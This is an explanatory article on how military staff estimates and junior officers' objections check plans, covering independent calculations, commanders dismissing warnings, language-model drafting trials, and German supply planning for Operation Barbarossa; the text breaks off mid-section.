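# Staff Estimates and Junior Officers' Objections as Checks on Military Plans

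## How a staff tests a plan before it is carried out

A headquarters staff is the group of officers and enlisted specialists who gather information, make calculations and write orders for a military commander. The commander makes the decisions and is responsible for the results, while the staff gives advice and does most of the work of turning decisions into instructions for thousands of people. No general can personally count the fuel, read every report on the enemy and measure every bridge, so staffs divide the work among sections, each handling one function.

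The split also helps a headquarters find mistakes early. While some officers draw up a plan, others work out for themselves whether the trucks, guns and supplies can sustain it, and may object if they can't. In trials in 2025 and 2026, language models drafted some of the documents in which officers record these judgements, and it is still unclear which checks remain when software does the drafting. The answer depends on what the checks consist of. The US Army is a useful example because it publishes its planning procedures in detail.

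US Army staff sections are named with a letter and a number. The letter is S in a battalion or brigade and G in a division or corps, which generals command. The number gives the function: 1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for supply and transport. A brigade's S-4 and a division's G-4 therefore do the same job at different scales (a brigade has a few thousand soldiers, a division usually more than ten thousand). Officers for fire support, engineering, air defence and other specialities work alongside the numbered sections.

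Each section of a staff knows things that the others do not. *Command and Staff Decision Processes* (1996), a teaching text from the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College, describes what each contributes. Personnel officers judge how ready the troops are. Intelligence officers study the ground and the enemy, and rank the enemy's possible moves by likelihood. Logistics officers judge how each proposed plan would affect supply and transport. All of them tell the commander whether a plan is feasible from the standpoint of their own field. The operations officer combines these judgments and recommends a plan. The commander also makes his own estimate, which includes leadership, morale and his subordinates' confidence, and uses it "as a cross-check of his staff's estimates".

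Officers outside a staff section sometimes know more about part of its work than its own members do. In *Modification of the planning process for sustainers part 2*, Menter and Terrell (2013) drew on long experience of training Army staffs to argue that most intelligence officers at battalion and brigade lack the training to estimate how the enemy supplies himself. A supply officer has had to hide depots and route convoys of his own, so he can better guess where the enemy's are. Menter and Terrell therefore wanted a supply specialist inside the intelligence cell.

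### The running estimate

A section keeps its judgement in a running estimate. The Army defines the term in ADP 5-0, its 2019 publication on how headquarters plan and conduct operations, as a continuous assessment with two purposes: to determine whether the current operation is going as the commander intended, and "if planned future operations are supportable". A plan is supportable when the available forces, supplies, transport and fire support can sustain it. Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, quote the definition in a paper of August 2024 for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, the Army's office for collecting experience from exercises and operations. (LSCO stands for large-scale combat operations, meaning war against another army.)

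The 2019 publication remains the reference. *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center that five US services share, cites it alongside the November 2024 edition of FM 5-0, the Army's planning manual. Headquarters that combine several services use the term "staff estimate" for much the same thing, a continual evaluation of how factors in one staff section's field affect the mission.

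Under the 2022 edition of FM 5-0, an estimate should include facts, assumptions, the status of friendly units two levels down, the enemy's activities and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risk. An officer who fills in the manual's template lists the people and equipment in his field, compares what the mission requires with what he has, and proposes ways to make up any shortfall. The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022) recommends that someone facing a blank form start with what they think they know, which means the forces available, their condition, the tasks and the facts.

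Facts are easier to handle than assumptions. When an officer has no verified data, he writes down an assumption, which planners treat as true without proof because they cannot continue planning without it. An assumed road speed soon becomes a number in a table, and a reader of the finished estimate may never notice that it was a guess.

The Army's 2022 staff manual, FM 6-0, also warns that sections that don't keep their estimates up to date may make errors or omissions that lead to "flawed plans or bad decisions".

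### Seven steps, and where an estimate can stop the plan

Running estimates provide information for the military decision-making process (MDMP), the Army's seven-step method for turning a mission into an order. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, an extract from a commercial handbook for staff officers, lists the steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, course of action comparison, course of action approval and orders production. A course of action is one possible way to carry out the mission.

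Receipt of mission is mostly administrative. The staff collects the order from the headquarters above, the maps and its own current estimates, and divides up the available time. The U.S. Army Command and General Staff College taught leaders to spend no more than a third of that time on planning and issuing the order and to leave the rest to their subordinates, since "a late plan cannot be executed". The staff has to fit every later check within this limit.

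The staff estimate first serves as a check during mission analysis, when the staff works out what the order requires. Suppose a brigade must cross a river, but its engineers have bridging for only half the width. Anyone who compares the task with the equipment available will see the shortfall before planners start to map out the crossing. An objection is less disruptive at this stage than at any later one, and the commander can ask the higher headquarters for more bridging, more time or a smaller task.

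During course of action development, planners sketch several candidates and discard those likely to fail. The college taught three tests. A concept is suitable if it accomplishes the mission and fits the intent of the next higher commander, and acceptable if the likely gain is worth the losses and the risk. Both tests are largely matters of judgement. Staff officers can mostly calculate the third, feasibility. They compare distances with rates of movement to see whether there is enough time, measure whether the roads and ground can hold the units, and calculate whether the means are sufficient, for instance whether the attacker will have enough strength at the decisive moment. If a concept fails any test, the commander must modify it or pick another.

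In course of action analysis, the staff wargames each surviving candidate against the enemy's probable replies, in rounds of action, reaction and counteraction. Each section accounts for its own function in every round. A supply officer who accepted the plan as a whole may find in the fourth round that the artillery would run out of ammunition a day early. The FM 5-0 template has a paragraph where the officer lists the issues, risks and deficiencies that enemy action would create in his field. Menter and Terrell advise supply planners to fill in the synchronization matrix, a chart of each unit's tasks against time, while the staff is still developing the candidates. Doing so makes the candidates more thorough and the wargame quicker.

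The sections then compare the candidate plans against common criteria, often in a table of scores, and each recommends the plan it can best support. A low rank from the supply section can change the choice, but high scores on other criteria can also outweigh it. A plan that ranks first for speed and surprise and last for supply may well have the best total, even if the brigade would run out of fuel. A flaw of that kind should be caught in the feasibility test, where one failure is enough to send the plan back.

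Once the commander has approved a course of action, the staff writes the order. The estimates become the basis for its annexes, the attachments that give each function's instructions, so a supply officer who called the plan "supportable" must now specify roads, hours and quantities. Rehearsal follows, and *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a staff handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, covers it in the chapter after the one on the operations order. Subordinate commanders go through the operation in sequence, typically over a map or a model of the ground, and two battalions may discover that they both plan to use the same bridge at the same hour. Even at this stage, the college wanted the commander and staff to confirm their estimates again, and to start over with a new concept if the situation had changed.

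Besides these steps, a staff section can record its refusal to agree with a proposal (nonconcurrence), and the commander can assign a group to attack the plan's assumptions (a red team).

### A fuel calculation

This example uses an imaginary brigade and invented numbers. The brigade burns 240,000 litres of fuel a day and plans to advance 100 km a day for three days. Its 30 tankers each carry 10,000 litres and drive 10 hours a day from a fixed depot. Loading takes no time, and the brigade cannot store surplus fuel.

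A hasty planner might stop at the capacity of the fleet. Thirty tankers hold 300,000 litres, the brigade needs 240,000, and all seems well. But the depot does not move and the brigade does, so each day's round trip is 200 km longer than the last. What the tankers can deliver in a day is

tankers × load × (hours × speed) ÷ (2 × distance from the depot).

On day three the brigade is 300 km out, so the round trip is 600 km. A tanker that averages 50 km/h covers 500 km in its 10 hours, or five-sixths of a trip, so the fleet delivers 300,000 × 5/6 = 250,000 litres. Fractions of a trip make sense here because tankers are spread along the road in a steady flow. The same calculation for each day, at two road speeds, gives the following results.

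| | Day one | Day two | Day three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from depot | 100 km | 200 km | 300 km |
| Fuel needed (litres) | 240,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Delivered at 50 km/h | 750,000 | 375,000 | 250,000 |
| Delivered at 25 km/h | 375,000 | 187,500 | 125,000 |

At 50 km/h the plan works on all three days, though on the third the margin is only one tanker load. The brigade can lose no more than one tanker, and the convoys must average at least 48 km/h. At 25 km/h the plan fails, leaving the brigade 52,500 litres short on day two and 115,000 short on day three. Storing the first day's surplus would not make up the shortage, because total deliveries over the three days would be 687,500 litres and the brigade needs 720,000.

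A supply officer who has done this calculation can offer the commander alternatives as well as an objection. At 25 km/h the brigade would need either 58 tankers on day three or a depot that is never more than about 156 km behind it. If it can have neither, it should halt at that distance until someone moves the fuel forward. The staff can take each of these options back into course of action development as a separate plan.

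### Why the second calculation has to be independent

All of this depends on the road speed. Suppose the operations section took 50 km/h from a planning table, the supply section copied that figure, and the road allows only 25 km/h after a week of rain. The operations officer concludes that the advance is possible. The supply officer does the fuel calculation correctly and agrees. Because both officers used the same speed, the supply officer's agreement adds no evidence about the road, even though it looks to the commander like confirmation from a second expert.

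Suppose instead that an engineer has driven the road and gives the supply officer a speed of 25 km/h. The two sections now disagree, somebody has to ask why, and the staff finds the flaw within an afternoon. The supply officer does the same arithmetic in both cases, but he gets the speed from a different source. Estimates are independent when their errors do not share a cause, such as the same data, assumption, superior or software.

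Menter and Terrell call time the supply officer's main adversary, since weather, terrain, route conditions and enemy activity all affect how long distribution takes. They urge supply officers to join in planning reconnaissance and to ask for drones, engineers or military police to look at convoy routes and report by a deadline, such as 0700 for a convoy that leaves at 0800. The supply section then has its own source for estimating how long distribution will take.

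Much else in staff work can make the sections' estimates less independent. The U.S. Army Command and General Staff College told officers to consult other sections to make sure their information was accurate. The FM 5-0 template requires all sections to use the same evaluation criteria. Harrell, Villanueva and colleagues (2024), in *Staff Processes in Large-scale Combat Operations Part 1*, call for "integrated" running estimates that reflect how each function affects the others. These demands are sensible, because the supply section must plan to meet the brigade where the operations section is sending it. But officers who share a plan easily come to share its inputs as well. The method itself can also be a common source of error. In April 2016 a change notice to the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), the manual on staff work at the time, corrected errors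 in how to weight evaluation criteria. Two sections that followed the uncorrected text could have agreed because they had made the same mistake.

Suppose three officers check a plan and each misses 30 percent of its flaws. If their misses are independent, the probability that a flaw gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent.

Now let a common cause, say a wrong map or a commander who has made his preference obvious, blind all three officers in one case out of five. Each officer still misses 30 percent of flaws overall. He misses everything in the blinded fifth of cases, so in the remaining four-fifths he must miss only 12.5 percent, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance that a flaw gets past all three is then

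0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202,

or about 20 percent, more than seven times as high as before. An inspector who examined each officer's record separately would see no difference between the two staffs, since every officer on either staff catches 70 percent of flaws.

| Number of checks | Flaws missed by all, independent | Flaws missed by all, common cause in one case in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
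| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 20.0% |

When a common cause makes every officer miss the problem in 20 percent of cases, a third or fourth check or better work by the existing officers barely lowers the joint miss rate. The rate can fall below 20 percent only if the common cause becomes rarer. If it occurs in 5 percent of cases and each officer still misses 30 percent overall, three checks together miss 6.7 percent. These rates are invented, and a real staff's errors would not divide so neatly. But whatever the figures, no number of checks can bring the joint miss rate below the share of cases in which the common cause affects them all. One program that wrote all three estimates could be a common cause of this kind.

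To counter shared beliefs, the Air Land Sea Space Application Center recommends that staff officers ask questions that could disprove the favoured view, test several explanations of the same evidence, and look for ways in which their preferred course of action may be wrong. The center also notes in its manual that the most confident person usually runs the working group, while others in the room may have the knowledge. The recommended habits help more against a mistaken belief held by people in the room than against a wrong number that everyone took from the same table, because officers can question only the assumptions that somebody remembers making.

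### What training observers see

The Army tests its division and corps headquarters in Warfighter exercises, simulated battles that the Mission Command Training Program runs. The program's observers describe estimates that fall well short of doctrine. According to Villanueva and colleagues, commanders frequently leave a meeting without what they need to know to make a decision, mostly because the running estimates are insufficient or incomplete. Staffs brief raw data, such as a unit's combat power as a percentage, the number of vehicles or the quantity of a class of supply, and believe they have given the commander what he needs.

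In the fuel example, the equivalent would be a slide reading "30 of 30 tankers serviceable, capacity 300,000 litres". The slide is accurate, but the brigade still runs short on the second day. "Supportable on day three only if convoys average 48 km/h" is a conclusion, and it also states the doubtful assumption, so someone can challenge it.

Villanueva and colleagues give several likely causes. Staff members, especially junior ones, do not know the context of the operation and so cannot tell which information matters. Some commanders are unable or unwilling to say what they need. The standard formats also put conclusions and recommendations at the end, where they become an afterthought. The paper recommends briefing the conclusion first and keeping the data in reserve. If 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, the commander should hear "nine", and the staff should be ready to show the rest when he asks. This would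 improve briefings, but it could also let errors through. A commander who hears only "nine" has no reason to ask where the four came from, and the four may be the figure that two sections share.

Estimates also go out of date. Harrell and colleagues imagine a division that loses half its bridging equipment in the middle of a river crossing, three hours before its next planning session and 14 hours before the next written order. The commander needs options at once, but they write that in exercises the staff often cannot supply them without more analysis. Units put most of their people and their decision makers on the day shift, and the running estimates are out of date by morning. Harrell and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to twenty years of counterinsurgency, when headquarters stayed in one place and had time for long schedules of meetings.

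According to the biographies in Small Wars Journal's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2*, a reprint of the August 2024 paper, three of its authors are majors who coach and observe division staffs for the training program, and one of them has taken part in more than 20 Warfighter exercises. They have seen the failures firsthand, but they do not count how many staffs failed or how often a poor estimate led to a bad plan, and finding fault is part of an observer's job. The two 2024 papers also share most of their authors, so by the arithmetic above they are closer to one independent source than to two.

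Menter and Terrell, a more independent source writing eleven years earlier about supply units, called ineffective analysis a problem throughout the Army. They blamed soldiers who had the data but lacked the skill, desire or time to work out what it meant. In *Military Decision-Making Process*, Kuczynski (2023) introduces a handbook that the Center for Army Lessons Learned issued to reverse negative trends in how staffs carried out that process at the Army's training centers. Observers there consistently found that staffs that had practised the process beforehand did better. Practice probably helps, but a commander who finds time for it before an exercise may also run a better headquarters in other ways, and the observers' reports cannot separate the two effects.

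## Three views of what catches the error

In the fuel example, a supply officer who warns that the brigade will run short on day two has done a second calculation using a road speed from his own source. He has also worked through the plan closely enough to see what it requires. His commander must then find more tankers, change the plan or explain why he will go ahead regardless. When a staff works by hand, these three things happen together, so planners have had little reason to ask which one catches the error.

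With language models, the parts can change separately. A headquarters can run many more calculations while its officers do less of the drafting labor (the extracting, calculating and writing that produces estimates, orders and annexes). The commander remains as free as before to ignore the results. Writers on military planning and intelligence disagree about which part matters most, though few put the question in those terms, and some of their evidence supports opposing views.

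### The separate calculation

Jensen and Tadross's *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (2023) describes a fictional colonel named Luddite who has spent days at a whiteboard drawing an attack around both of the enemy's flanks, like Hannibal's encirclement of the Romans at Cannae. Major Turing, a junior officer on the planning team, uses a language model to test whether the offensive is feasible, comparing current intelligence reports and imagery with projections of the fuel it would need. The results contradict the colonel and point to alternatives that make better use of the formation's resources. She offers to check them with officers and sergeants who know the area well, and tries to explain that his plan depends on assumptions nobody has validated. The colonel replies, "This is what I want!" and tells her to stop playing with the model and turn his drawing into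 a slide.

With the model, Turing can test the concept while her superior is still drawing it. Without it, a major who doubted a colonel's plan might have to persuade the supply section to spend an evening on fuel tables, and by then the staff could be writing the order. A staff can also repeat an estimate whenever the facts change if it takes little work.

In *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Weist and Kepley use a real exercise to make the case. Weist is a retired lieutenant colonel who teaches tactics at the Command and General Staff College, and Kepley is a major studying there. In the exercise, two students built several agents, which are language models with standing instructions and a set of documents to work from. One agent wrote running estimates for every function and listed shortfalls, assumptions and tasks. Another played the intelligence specialist and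 worked only from the intelligence annex, the base order and the relevant doctrine. The two students finished mission analysis in less than half the time a staff of fourteen took.

Weist and Kepley expect the time saved to allow more iterations and deeper analysis, and to leave officers less tired. They also want software to supply expertise that a section lacks. They say its impartiality exposes hidden assumptions, but they give no example of one.

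These benefits address the stale estimates and gaps in expertise that people who train Army staffs keep reporting. In the fuel example, an officer with four annexes to write will probably do the calculation once. A program could run all night, repeat the calculation whenever a tanker broke down or rain closed a road, and alert the supply officer as soon as the convoys fell below the speed they needed.

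Such estimates may not be independent, though. In the staff college exercise, one agent wrote the estimates for all the functions from one set of documents, so a wrong figure in the base order could appear in all of them, and running that agent ten times would not expose the mistake.

Language models were also weak at arithmetic when Jensen and Tadross reported on Hermes, an experimental model that volunteers from Scale AI, where Tadross worked, had adapted for a planning exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. Students questioned it about regional economies, election timetables and an adversary's use of blockades and submarines, and it did well on doctrine. But Jensen and Tadross conceded that language models "tend to struggle with distances and counting", which make up most of a fuel estimate. None of the uses they report resembles Turing's check on the colonel's plan.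 They concluded that falsification, the attempt to prove an answer wrong, was still a human responsibility.

Weist and Kepley answer critics who would rather have people do the drafting. These critics fear automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. They also fear that junior officers who no longer write estimates will lose the skill, and that tidy plans will conceal trade-offs a human staff would have argued about. Weist and Kepley reply that officers should validate the output, learn how to instruct the software, and be as sceptical of it as they would be of any staff recommendation. They argue that this would preserve the useful friction and free officers from rote work. Their answer holds only if officers are about as good at finding faults in estimates they did not write as in those they did.

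### The officer who does the work

Some planners think the slowness of drafting orders by hand was useful. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, draws on his work as a Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan. He writes that before AI, planning took so much labour that staffs could not produce a coherent plan quickly, "forcing planners to dwell on complex issues".

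Suppose an officer is writing the tasks for a division with one brigade in reserve. He writes that the reserve will guard a bridge. An hour later, he writes that it will follow the main attack. Both tasks need the same brigade at the same time, so he has to ask the commander which he wants. A language model might write that the reserve "follows the main attack while remaining prepared to secure the bridge", which reads well but leaves the choice unmade.

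Denzel spends only that one sentence on the value of slow work. Most of his article is about plans in which evenly weighted objectives and long lists of tasks hide choices that nobody has made. He has seen staffs treat a model's coherent recommendation as a substitute for a decision. He proposes that planners show the commander several machine-made versions of a plan, with an analysis of where each one fails.

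In his own best example, quickly produced drafts exposed a contradiction. Planners at U.S. Forces Japan used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and other models to describe the command's roles, missions and functions. Every version was defensible but failed somewhere, usually because it put one role above another. New versions took so little work that the planners could compare the failures. They advised the commander to accept three distinct roles instead of forcing them under a single purpose. A team that had worked for weeks on one version might have defended it. The planners' habit of looking for where each version failed seems to have mattered more here than the labour of writing.

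Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, emphasize ownership. They argue that good staff officers treat a problem as their own because the commander will act on their recommendation and soldiers' lives depend on the result. An officer can use AI to improve his understanding, but "the person, not the machine, will brief the plan and own the consequences". Officers should therefore, they say, think a problem through before they put it to a model, and stop using the model as soon as they begin to lose their understanding of the plan. They describe a 2025 war game in which one player said "The machine said it was okay" to defend a flawed plan.

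Wilcox and Metcalf also fear that officers who routinely hand the thinking to software will not develop the judgement that officers build over a career. If they are right, a headquarters could introduce drafting software and see no harm for years, because its majors and colonels learned to plan by hand. The trouble would start when lieutenants who had never written an estimate reached those ranks and had to judge other people's.

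A second exercise in their article is harder to fit to their argument. In July 2025, Army strategists in training wrote policy proposals in response to an imagined Chinese cyberattack. The students left out Taiwan, and the model they were using did not mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf see the model's omission as a failure of abductive reasoning, by which they mean inference about situations without precedent, but the students made the same omission. The lead facilitator, who had seen other students' proposals fail in the same way, noticed the gap. He was an outsider with a different source of knowledge, much like the engineer in the fuel example who has driven the road. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

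Writing an estimate is also separate from feeling responsible for it. An officer may feel responsible for an estimate that somebody else wrote, or write one himself without much thought. The staffs whose incomplete estimates observers criticised in 2024 had as much incentive as any other staff to take responsibility for their work.

Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, three captains on a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division, take a position between the advocates of software and the defenders of drafting. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, they describe how they used AI tools during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. They gave the software work that involved much clerical labour and little judgement, such as extracting tasks and deadlines from the division's order and keeping the brigade's documents consistent with one another.

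Software also drafted orders from speech. The plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Half an hour later, the software had produced a draft order from the transcript. The officers and the commander developed the courses of action by hand. They did not let the software determine the commander's intent, accept risk, authorise fires or sign orders.

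Lajeunesse and colleagues agree with Weist and Kepley that time saved on drafting becomes time for thought. They also share the worry about fluent text that is wrong, which they call "hidden confidence". Some of their drafts named control measures that did not exist or got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors, but the weakness that Jensen and Tadross noted in 2023 remained. The captains want every brigade to name a validator for each class of document before it adopts the tools, and they think a brigade that skips this step is worse off than one without AI.

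An officer named as validator is still responsible for the staff work but no longer writes it. Whether that is enough to catch errors depends on what officers learn from doing the clerical work. An engineer whose brigade has bridging for only half the river may not notice the shortfall if a program has already listed the tasks for him. The captains also complain that the commander's intent gets lost when officers turn a spoken plan into a written order. But writing the plan down can also expose errors, because the officer finds out what the speaker left unsaid.

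### The commander's duty to answer

Major Turing did the calculation, understood the plan and took responsibility for the problem, but the colonel still ignored her. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that most major intelligence failures happen this way. He was writing about national intelligence, where the decision makers are presidents and prime ministers, and he held that authorities "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". *Crisis and Intelligence*, Kitchens's study adapted from a 1984 conference talk, quotes Betts's view that collectors of raw information have seldom made the most crucial mistakes, analysts have made them occasionally, and the decision makers who read the analysis have made them most often.

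Trujillo explains the reasoning in an essay for E-International Relations. Evidence about an enemy is often ambiguous. If analysts hedge, the reader can pick the part of the estimate that suits him, and if they simplify, he never learns how uncertain the estimate was. Either way, he relies on what he already believes. During the Vietnam War, military agencies judged operations more optimistically than the CIA did, and policymakers who had both assessments leaned towards the optimistic one.

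Betts expected little from the usual remedies. One was multiple advocacy, in which several advisers argue rival positions before the leader. He warned that if the advisers have equal standing but the data are poor and time is short, the debate strengthens wrong arguments along with right ones. A leader who is not an expert also has trouble judging between experts who disagree, as a commander would if his operations officer insisted on 50 km/h and his supply officer on 25.

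Leaders also have a respectable reason to dismiss warnings, since most predictions of disaster turn out to be false. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and heard forecasts of war year after year. "I denied it each time. I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. He was right in about 96 percent of those years but missed both world wars.

False alarms discredit the people who raise them. Israel's military command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. Betts, citing the scholar Michael Handel, writes that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility after the May alarm proved wrong. Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues.

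Betts therefore explains why strategic intelligence fails but offers little remedy. He denied that organisational fixes for analysis and communication could prevent such failures, and he did not claim that a duty to reply would. Anyone applying his argument to a military staff has to add that if commanders can dismiss a correct estimate without effort, a rule requiring them to give reasons should make dismissal harder and leave a record for others to examine. Nonconcurrence is a mild form of such a rule, since the proposer must answer it. Colonel Luddite would have to write down a better reason than "This is what I want!", though the rule cannot make anybody believe the estimate.

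Denzel lends this position some support from inside a modern headquarters. He thinks the scarcest resource in such a headquarters is now "the willingness to say no". A balanced plan lets a commander avoid blame because it never states which objective came first or which risk he accepted. Once he states both, people can trace the outcome to his decision.

In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) applied his thesis to the surprise attacks of the mid-twentieth century. For example, Stalin had ample warning of the German invasion of 1941 but believed he could prevent it by not taking defensive measures that looked provocative.

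Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, disputes the premise that warnings are usually available. He argues that the Americans at Pearl Harbor in 1941 had too little specific intelligence and that their leaders responded poorly to what they had. Before the Battle of Midway six months later, they had precise information about Japanese plans and commanders who were ready to believe it. Dahl concludes that preventing a surprise attack requires both precise intelligence and receptive commanders. First Lieutenant Reinhold, who reviewed the book for an Air Force journal, found the comparison of Pearl Harbor with Midway convincing but thought the nine shorter cases cursory. If Dahl is right, the quality of the staff estimate matters too. A commander can do more with "the convoys must average 48 km/h," which he can check, than with "supply will be difficult."

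Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024) is closer to Betts. She sat in on a meeting where American officers argued for more than 90 minutes over what would count as an unmistakable sign of coming war, and they disagreed more at the end than at the start. In her account of Pearl Harbor, the commanders in Hawaii had ample warning but waited for more information to remove the doubt. She wants planners to stop writing plans that depend on certainty.

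In her account of Israel in 1973, leaders were not solely to blame. Israeli intelligence worked from a set of beliefs known as "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not attack without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack. Analysts therefore watched Egypt's airfields while its army prepared to cross the Suez Canal. Requiring leaders to answer the analysts would not have exposed the false assumption, because the analysts shared it. After the war, an official commission recommended more room for dissent in intelligence analysis. Copple finds the same habits before the Hamas attack of October 2023, which supports Betts's claim that reforms decay.

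Marrin, a former CIA analyst whom Trujillo quotes in the same E-International Relations essay, gives another reason why leaders ignore analysis. They have usually assessed the matter themselves, so the analysts' work duplicates a judgement they have already formed. Army commanders also make their own estimates, and a general who has reached his conclusion may assume that the error is in the supply section's contrary estimate rather than in his own.

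All these studies have trouble counting warnings. Historians who work backwards from a disaster will nearly always find somebody who warned of it, but they are less likely to find the warnings that leaders rightly dismissed. Betts returned to the problem of measurement in his contribution to Immerman, Betts and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of Intelligence*. He wrote that American agencies had greatly improved their analysts' training since the Cold War, but that he had "no idea" how to measure whether the analysts' accuracy or influence had risen as a result.

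### Four questions that divide them

Few of these writers say what evidence would change their minds, but their arguments imply different answers to four questions that historical cases and software trials can help settle.

| Question | If the separate calculation catches errors | If the officer who does the work catches them | If the commander's duty to answer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a second estimate find real flaws? | Yes, when its data and assumptions are its own | Yes, when an officer has worked it out himself | Yes, but often the commander has already had a warning |
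| Are objectors right, and do commanders listen? | They are right when they have figures, and the figures persuade | They are right about the parts they worked on | They are right often enough, but commanders listen mainly when they must reply |
| Does a reviewer find errors in a draft he did not write? | Yes, if he checks it against the sources | Far fewer than he would find by writing it | Some, but it matters only if he can make the commander respond |
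| Can software object? | Yes, a contrary result is an objection | Only in form, because nobody has understood or owned it | It can, but a commander can ignore it at no cost |

On the first question, a case supports the calculation only if the estimate gave the planners new information and the plan changed, or would have changed under a commander who read the estimate. A correct estimate is not enough, because Major Turing's was correct in the story and the colonel's plan still went ahead as a slide. Testing whether the officer's own labour matters would require comparing estimates officers worked out themselves with estimates they received ready-made.

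Any count of junior officers' objections should include the mistaken ones that commanders rightly overruled. If most objections are mistaken, a commander who must answer every one will spend his planning time on false alarms. If most are sound but commanders ignore them, better staff estimates will not help much.

The captains' compromise depends on the answer to the third question, because their validators have to notice a wrong travel time in a well-formatted paragraph, late in a planning cycle, with the next document waiting. Weist and Kepley need the same thing from the officers who check their agents' estimates. If reviewers catch most such errors, a staff can hand over much of its drafting and keep the check, but otherwise a validator's name on the document mainly identifies whom to blame for a mistake.

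Whether software can object depends partly on what counts as an objection. A program can report that a plan fails below 48 km/h. At Fort Polk, the brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write pointed questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the fire support plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. He took the questions into the meeting himself, so the staff faced a senior officer who wanted answers. When a warning appears only on a screen, no officer is there to demand an answer. Elazar lost his colleagues' confidence after one false alarm, and a commander may well stop reading on-screen warnings after a few.

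## Supply, transport and fire-support estimates that contradicted the plan

When an operation fails for lack of fuel, aircraft or guns, the staff may have miscalculated the need, a superior may have overruled a correct estimate, or nobody may have made an estimate at all. Faster calculation could help when the estimate is missing, but it does little when a commander already has the right figure and rejects it.

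Five operations between 1941 and 2022 provide examples. All of them went badly, at least at first, so they do not show how often a supply section stops a bad plan before it is carried out.

### Germany's supply estimates for 1941

Germany meant to defeat the Soviet Union in one summer campaign, Operation Barbarossa. In November 1940 General Eduard Wagner, the army's quartermaster general, told Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff, that he could provide fuel for an advance of roughly 700 to 800 km, and food and ammunition for about twenty days. The army would then have to halt while the railways caught up. Moscow lay about 1,000 km from the border. David Stahel, who examines the supply planning in *Operation Barbarossa and Germany's Defeat in the East* (2009), thinks the campaign had already failed by August 1941.

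As in the fuel example, the difficulty was trucks and distance. According to Weapons and Warfare's summary of Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War* (1977), each army group had a single railway line and depended on a ramshackle and much too small fleet of trucks for the rest. *Operation Barbarossa from a Modern Logistics Planning Perspective* (2025) reports that General Gercke ran rail and water transport while Wagner ran the trucks, so no single general controlled the transfer of supplies from train to truck.

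Friedrich Paulus, Halder's deputy, tested the plan in war games. A U.S. Army history of the German planning dates the games to November and December 1940, before Hitler's directive of 18 December. The players found that the front widened as the armies moved east and that the available divisions were barely enough to cover it. They also expected a halt of about three weeks near the Dnieper to bring up supplies. The supply staff's calculation pointed to the same stop, well short of Moscow, and Halder, the chief of staff, knew of both estimates.

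Halder and his planners kept the plan despite the limit the supply staff had calculated. They expected to destroy the Red Army west of the Dnieper and the Dvina, after which supply shortages farther east would hardly matter. Van Creveld concluded that when the goals exceeded the means, the planners persuaded themselves that their first calculations had been too cautious.

Nobody had checked that belief independently. In September 1940 Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, tried to get an unprejudiced view by ordering his deputy, Walter Warlimont, to prepare a separate plan. WW2 Clash's *Paulus Develops Marcks Plan*, a hobbyist's history, says the result differed from the army's earlier plan only in operational detail because both used the intelligence officer Eberhard Kinzel's estimate of Soviet strength. In August 1941 Halder wrote in his diary that the staff had expected about 200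 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

Supply did run short. Halder's diary, quoted in the CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point*, records 30 or 40 supply trains a day for the whole front in late July. On 7 August he noted that the number should rise to 58, and it averaged 59 by 11 September. Two weeks later the armies were due to get 26 trainloads of fuel a day but needed 30. By mid-November, 30 percent of the cars and trucks were gone and another 55 percent needed repair.

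Historians still disagree about how much this mattered. Russel Stolfi, quoted in the forum thread *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, argues that German engineers had converted the railway as far as Smolensk by the end of July, and that it could have supported an advance on Moscow before mid-August. Davie notes in *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* that van Creveld and others followed German accounts, which emphasise the poor state of the Soviet network. Van Creveld thought the Germans came closer to their aims than their means suggested, and in Weapons and Warfare's *1941 USSR’s railway system* he credits the troops' determination. The long halt near Smolensk fits Wagner's forecast, but Hitler also sent armoured forces south towards Kiev in August, so the halt alone does not prove that supply stopped the army.

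### An outside calculation with the wrong numbers

In the winter of 1941–42 American analysts at the Office of the Coordinator of Information, a new intelligence agency, made their own estimate of the same campaign. They wanted to know whether transport had held the Germans back and would do so again in 1942. According to a later CIA account, they had almost no data. They followed the German divisions day by day in the *New York Times*, sorted the fighting into seven types and eight periods, and worked out what each kind of division would consume in each kind of fighting. For ammunition they adapted US Army rates to German weapons. They then compared the total with what the railways could carry.

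The CIA's review checked the results against Halder's diary and other evidence from after the war.

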